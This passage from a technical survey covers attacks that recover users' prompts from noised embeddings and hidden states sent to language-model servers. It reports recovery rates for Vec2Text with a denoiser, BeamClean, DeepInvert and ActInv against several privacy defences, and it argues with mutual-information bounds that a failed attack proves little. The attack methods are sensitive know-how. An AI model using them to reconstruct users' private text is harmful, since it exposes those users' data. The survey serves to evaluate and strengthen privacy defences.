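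The attacker then trains Vec2Text on the denoised embeddings and finally adjusts both networks together. The table gives BLEU scores for two embedding models, GTR and GTE.

| Attack | Noise on the target | BLEU, GTR | BLEU, GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | No | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | Yes | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Vec2Text trained on noised embeddings | Yes | 19.2 | 12.5 |
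| Denoiser, then Vec2Text | Yes | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| Denoiser and Vec2Text trained together | Yes | 48.8 | 31.5 |

By the data-processing inequality, a denoised embedding can't contain more information about the text than the noised one, so the improvement from 13.5 to 48.8 comes entirely from better use of the same information. The first-stage denoiser removed only 29% of the squared error on GTR, but that was enough to nearly double the score of the attack trained on noised embeddings.

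The attack still worked when the noise differed from the level used in training. With twice the standard deviation, its BLEU score on GTR was 39.7. It also worked on medical exam questions, a kind of text absent from its training data, scoring 48.7, compared with 66.9 without noise. It scored only 7.9 on news articles, but Vec2Text scored only 10.2 on them without noise. All the tests used outputs of at most 32 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long documents.

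This may not be the strongest attack either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can estimate the clean embeddings of texts it chooses by submitting each one repeatedly. Averaging the noisy embeddings would then give the attacker clean training targets, which this attack does not use.

An upper bound on the mutual information would not have supported the earlier confidence in this noise. Wang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.918 between noised and clean GTR embeddings, which implies that the clean embedding's squared length is about 5.3 times that of the noise. Putting this ratio into the formula for representations of limited length gives

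(768/2) ln(1 + 5.3) ≈ 710 nats.

A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 can contain at most 376 nats, so the bound doesn't rule out recovering the whole text. The bound doesn't prove that the text is recoverable, but calculating it would have shown that Vec2Text's failure was the only evidence of protection.

### Adding a language model to the attack

For noise on individual token embeddings, the usual test is the nearest-neighbour attack, which decodes each token separately. Kale and colleagues' attack, BeamClean, also considers which sequences of words are plausible. It gives each candidate token a score:

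probability density of the noise that would explain the observed vector × probability of the token given the preceding text.

A language model supplies the second factor. BeamClean keeps the most promising partial sequences, extends each by one token, and re-estimates the noise as it goes. The attacker needs the embedding table but not the rest of the model on the server.

The token tests used MRPC, a collection of sentences from news stories, and the personal data came from a separate set of prompts. The attack used Llama 3.2 1B as its language model.

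| Target | Noise | Nearest neighbour | BeamClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama tokens | Laplace, ε = 8.5 | 18% | 86% |
| Llama tokens | Gaussian, ε = 15 | 42.1% | 74.3% |
| Personal data | Laplace, ε = 8.5 | 1.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-2 tokens | Laplace, ε ≈ 9.6 | 17% | 77% |

Someone who had run only the nearest-neighbour attack would have concluded that 98% of the personal data was safe. The GPT-2 result shows that an attacker can use a different language model from the one under attack, although Kale and colleagues made this test easier by considering only tokens that occur in MRPC.

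The inequality d(p‖q) ≤ I gives a minimum leakage for each success rate. Suppose an attacker can guess 5% of tokens without seeing any message (q = 0.05). Recovering 18% with the messages (p = 0.18) then requires a leakage of at least 0.11 nats per token, and recovering 86% requires at least 2.2 nats. The messages carried the same information in both tests, but the stronger attack gives a lower bound on leakage about 20 times as high.

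The language model may not account for all of BeamClean's advantage over the nearest-neighbour attack. The nearest-neighbour attack uses Euclidean distance, which suits Gaussian noise. If Laplace noise is independent in each coordinate, the sum of absolute differences is the better distance, and when the noise is heavy, switching to it helps about as much as halving the noise variance. Kale and colleagues don't report how much of BeamClean's advantage comes from the noise model and how much from the language model.

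BeamClean was written entirely by employees of Protopia AI, which sells the Stained Glass Transform, and it presents its results as evidence that learned, input-dependent noise is necessary and robust. But the paper tests only noise that ignores the input, so its results count against simple noise without supporting the learned kind. Colleagues did later test the BeamClean attack on the Stained Glass Transform, and it did no better than the nearest-neighbour attack.

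### How neighbouring tokens reveal each other

The noised embeddings of other tokens can also contain information about a token. Suppose a restaurant prompt includes "hot soup" or "cold salad" with a probability of 45% each, or "cold soup" or "hot salad" with a probability of 5% each. The device adds independent noise to each word's embedding. From each word's own noised embedding, the attacker identifies the first word correctly 70% of the time and the second 95% of the time, because the second word's embedding is more isolated.

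To guess the first word from the second reading alone, the attacker picks "hot" after reading "soup" and "cold" after reading "salad". This succeeds if the phrase is a common one and the reading is right, or if the phrase is uncommon and the reading is wrong:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%.

| What the attacker uses | Information about the first word (nats) | Best success rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
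| First reading | 0.082 | 70% | 70% |
| Second reading | 0.288 | 86% | 86% |
| Both readings | 0.328 | 86% | 88% |

The attacker learns more about the first word from the second word's noised embedding than from the first word's own. An engineer who measured only each word against its own noised embedding would report 0.082 nats and a limit of 70%. The attacker would exceed that limit, because it holds only for an attacker who sees Y₁ alone. When the attacker sees both Y₁ and Y₂, the relevant quantity is I(X₁;Y₁,Y₂), which by the chain rule equals I(X₁;Y₁) plus the nonnegative term I(X₁;Y₂|Y₁).

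If each noised embedding depends only on its own token and the noise is independent across positions, the sum of the mutual information values for each position is an upper bound on the leakage about the whole phrase. The same bound applies to any single word, because a word cannot leak more than the phrase containing it. In the example, the sum is 0.577 nats, while the two readings together contain 0.535 nats of information about the phrase.

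This limit is too loose to be very useful for long prompts. At 0.06 nats per token, an attacker who reads only a uniform token's own message succeeds less than 1% of the time. A 100-token prompt may carry 6 nats in total, and the limit then allows an attacker who reads every message to recover one particular token 57% of the time. Reaching that rate would require the other 99 messages to contain an unusual amount of information about that token. A tighter limit would have to account for how words in real text depend on each other.

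### Attackers who learn from intercepted messages

A server that handles many users can store their noised representations and train on them, even without knowing the original texts. In August 2026, Huang, Hong and Wei's *DeepInvert* used this to attack nine defences for language models. The attacker knows the model's architecture and simulates the defence on its own texts, which gives it noised representations whose original texts it knows. It also trains on intercepted representations by hiding parts of each one and rewarding the attack network for consistent predictions.

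The next table gives the share of tokens recovered from film reviews processed by RoBERTa, a small language model. TextObfuscator moves the representations of similar words closer together and adds noise. ObfusLM secretly reorders the vocabulary and mixes the embeddings of similar tokens. Santext and Custext randomly replace words with similar ones. InvBert is an older attack that trains only on the simulated examples. The search attacks look for embeddings that reproduce the observed representation.

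| Defence | Nearest neighbour | Best of three search attacks | InvBert | DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextObfuscator (ε = 3) | 0% | 0.8% | 79.3% | 91.6% |
| ObfusLM (ε = 0.1) | 17.5% | 17.7% | 26.2% | 73.5% |
| Santext (ε = 3) | 56.6% | 64.5% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| Custext (ε = 3) | 81.1% | 91.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |

TextObfuscator is the clearest example of a defence that can wrongly appear safe. Four different attacks recovered almost nothing from it, but two others recovered most of the text.

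DeepInvert's 73.5% recovery against ObfusLM depends on training with the same messages it then decodes. A server can do this because it already has those messages. When Huang and colleagues excluded the target messages from training, recovery fell to 54.5%, and without any intercepted messages it was 34.4%. Recovery was 47.1% when the attacker's own texts came from Wikipedia instead of film reviews.

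Small technical choices also mattered a great deal. Against DPNR, a defence that adds noise to rescaled representations, rescaling the intercepted vectors before the attack raised recovery from 60.5% to 86.6% at ε = 15. Rescaling can't add information, so a tester who skipped this step would have overstated the protection.

Some defences did withstand DeepInvert. DP-Forward, which limits the length of the whole representation before adding noise, kept recovery to 8.4% on medical questions sent to Llama 3 8B, compared with 8.0% for the weaker InvBert attack. But the noise also made the model useless, reducing the overlap between its answers and the reference answers from 80.4% to 2.3%. Huang and colleagues found a better balance for simple tasks. When the server only had to judge whether a film review was positive, some defences with formal privacy guarantees kept accuracy good and recovery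 low.

### Attacks on a model's hidden states

When the device runs several layers of a language model, the attacker sees hidden states instead of token embeddings. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of attacker on these states. One has the model's weights and searches for an input that would produce the observed states. The other doesn't have the weights but can collect states for its own texts, and trains a second model to translate states back into text. Without any defence, the attacker with the weights recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with an F1 score of 86.9%.

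Under Laplace noise, the trained translator was a greater threat than the search, even though the search had access to the model's weights. The search recovered nothing meaningful even at the lightest noise tested, because small errors in the states disrupted it. The translator worked as well as before at noise levels that only slightly reduced the model's usefulness. Testing only the search would have made the defence look much safer than it was.

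Dong and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings before the first layer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected the translator but reduced the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, to below 40%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 stopped the attack but also reduced the score to about 25%, the level of random guessing.

Dong and colleagues measured success in the noise tests by similarity of meaning, which can be high even when names or numbers are wrong. The translator did much worse on programming prompts than on medical ones, because its training texts covered general topics. It also sometimes left out whole sentences.

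In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the server the weights of the device's five layers. Their attack, ActInv, adjusts all the token embeddings at once until they reproduce the observed states, then looks up the nearest token for each. They measured precision, the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct, on general questions averaging 36 tokens.

At a noise level of 0.1, precision was 94.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and 95.6% for Falcon3-1B. At a level of 1, it fell to 3.6% for Qwen but only to 78.7% for Falcon. The effect of a given noise level depends on how large the representation's own values are, so a setting that protects one model may not protect another. Fan and colleagues report that the strongest noise also made the server's answers useless.

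Fan and colleagues also compared four attacks on a different defence, which sets the smallest half of the activations to zero and adds no noise. On Qwen3-8B, the average of precision and recall ranged from 18.6% for Luo and colleagues' attack to 96.6% for ActInv. The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Luo and colleagues had reported accuracy above 90% for their attack, but it scored only 43.1% when Fan and colleagues ran it without any defence. An attack can fail because someone set it up poorly, and designers testing their own defence have little incentive to check.

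### A defence that relied on distance correlation

People have also argued for defences using measures of dependence other than mutual information. Several systems show the server a language model's hidden states in shuffled order. Their designers argued that there were too many possible orders for anyone to search. Some also relied on a theorem about distance correlation, which measures how well distances between inputs match distances between outputs.

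Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, broke three of these systems. They started with unshuffled states and decoded the prompt from left to right, much like the search described by Nikolaou and colleagues. Because a model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, they accepted near matches. On 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, the attack recovered at least 99.7% of the prompts perfectly at every layer tested. Extended versions were almost as successful on shuffled states. Thomas and colleagues argue that the distance-correlation theorem didn't predict their attack because it doesn't apply to language models.

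The number of possible orders was also the wrong measure of privacy, because the values stay the same when a device shuffles a vector's coordinates. An attacker can sort these values, sort the values that each candidate token would produce, and compare the two lists without working out the order.

Distance correlation can miss a complete leak. Suppose a device replaces each of 1,000 equally likely codes, numbered 1 to 1,000, with another number from a fixed, randomly scrambled list. Codes that are close together usually have replacements that are far apart, so the distance correlation is typically only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But anyone with the list can recover every code. The true mutual information is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, the full entropy of the code, but an estimator that looked only for smooth relationships could still give a value close to zero and miss the leak as distance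 correlation does.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with particular training data and settings, did not recover the chosen target. Another target may still be recoverable. In Yoon and colleagues' system, an 8-billion-parameter model on the server correctly answered 59% of the questions in one medical test set from the noised vectors. Whoever controls that server can read a likely diagnosis from the model's answer, even if their reconstruction of the prompt is nonsense.

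An attack's failure also doesn't show that later attacks will fail. A server can store the vectors it receives, and the user can't add more noise to them afterwards. Anyone who released embeddings in 2023 because Vec2Text failed on them now faces the denoising attack of 2026. A valid upper bound on the mutual information would apply to both attacks.

Sometimes a tester can run the best possible attack and so does not need a bound. In the earlier example with 1,280 independent coordinates, equally likely tokens and Gaussian noise with 100 times the variance of the signal, no attack on a single token can beat the nearest-neighbour attack. That attack would succeed about 20% of the time, according to an approximate calculation for randomly drawn embeddings. The upper bound from mutual information is 60%, so a designer who relied on it would add more noise than necessary.

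For real prompts, the best attack would need the true probability of every possible text. Nobody knows these probabilities, so attackers use language models to approximate them. BeamClean used a model with only a billion parameters, and a better one could recover more from the same messages. A ceiling on attackers' success must also allow for better models. The log-determinant bound on the mutual information doesn't depend on how good the attacker's language model is, but the prior success rate has to be that of the best possible guesser. A designer who bases that rate on today's language models may set it too low.
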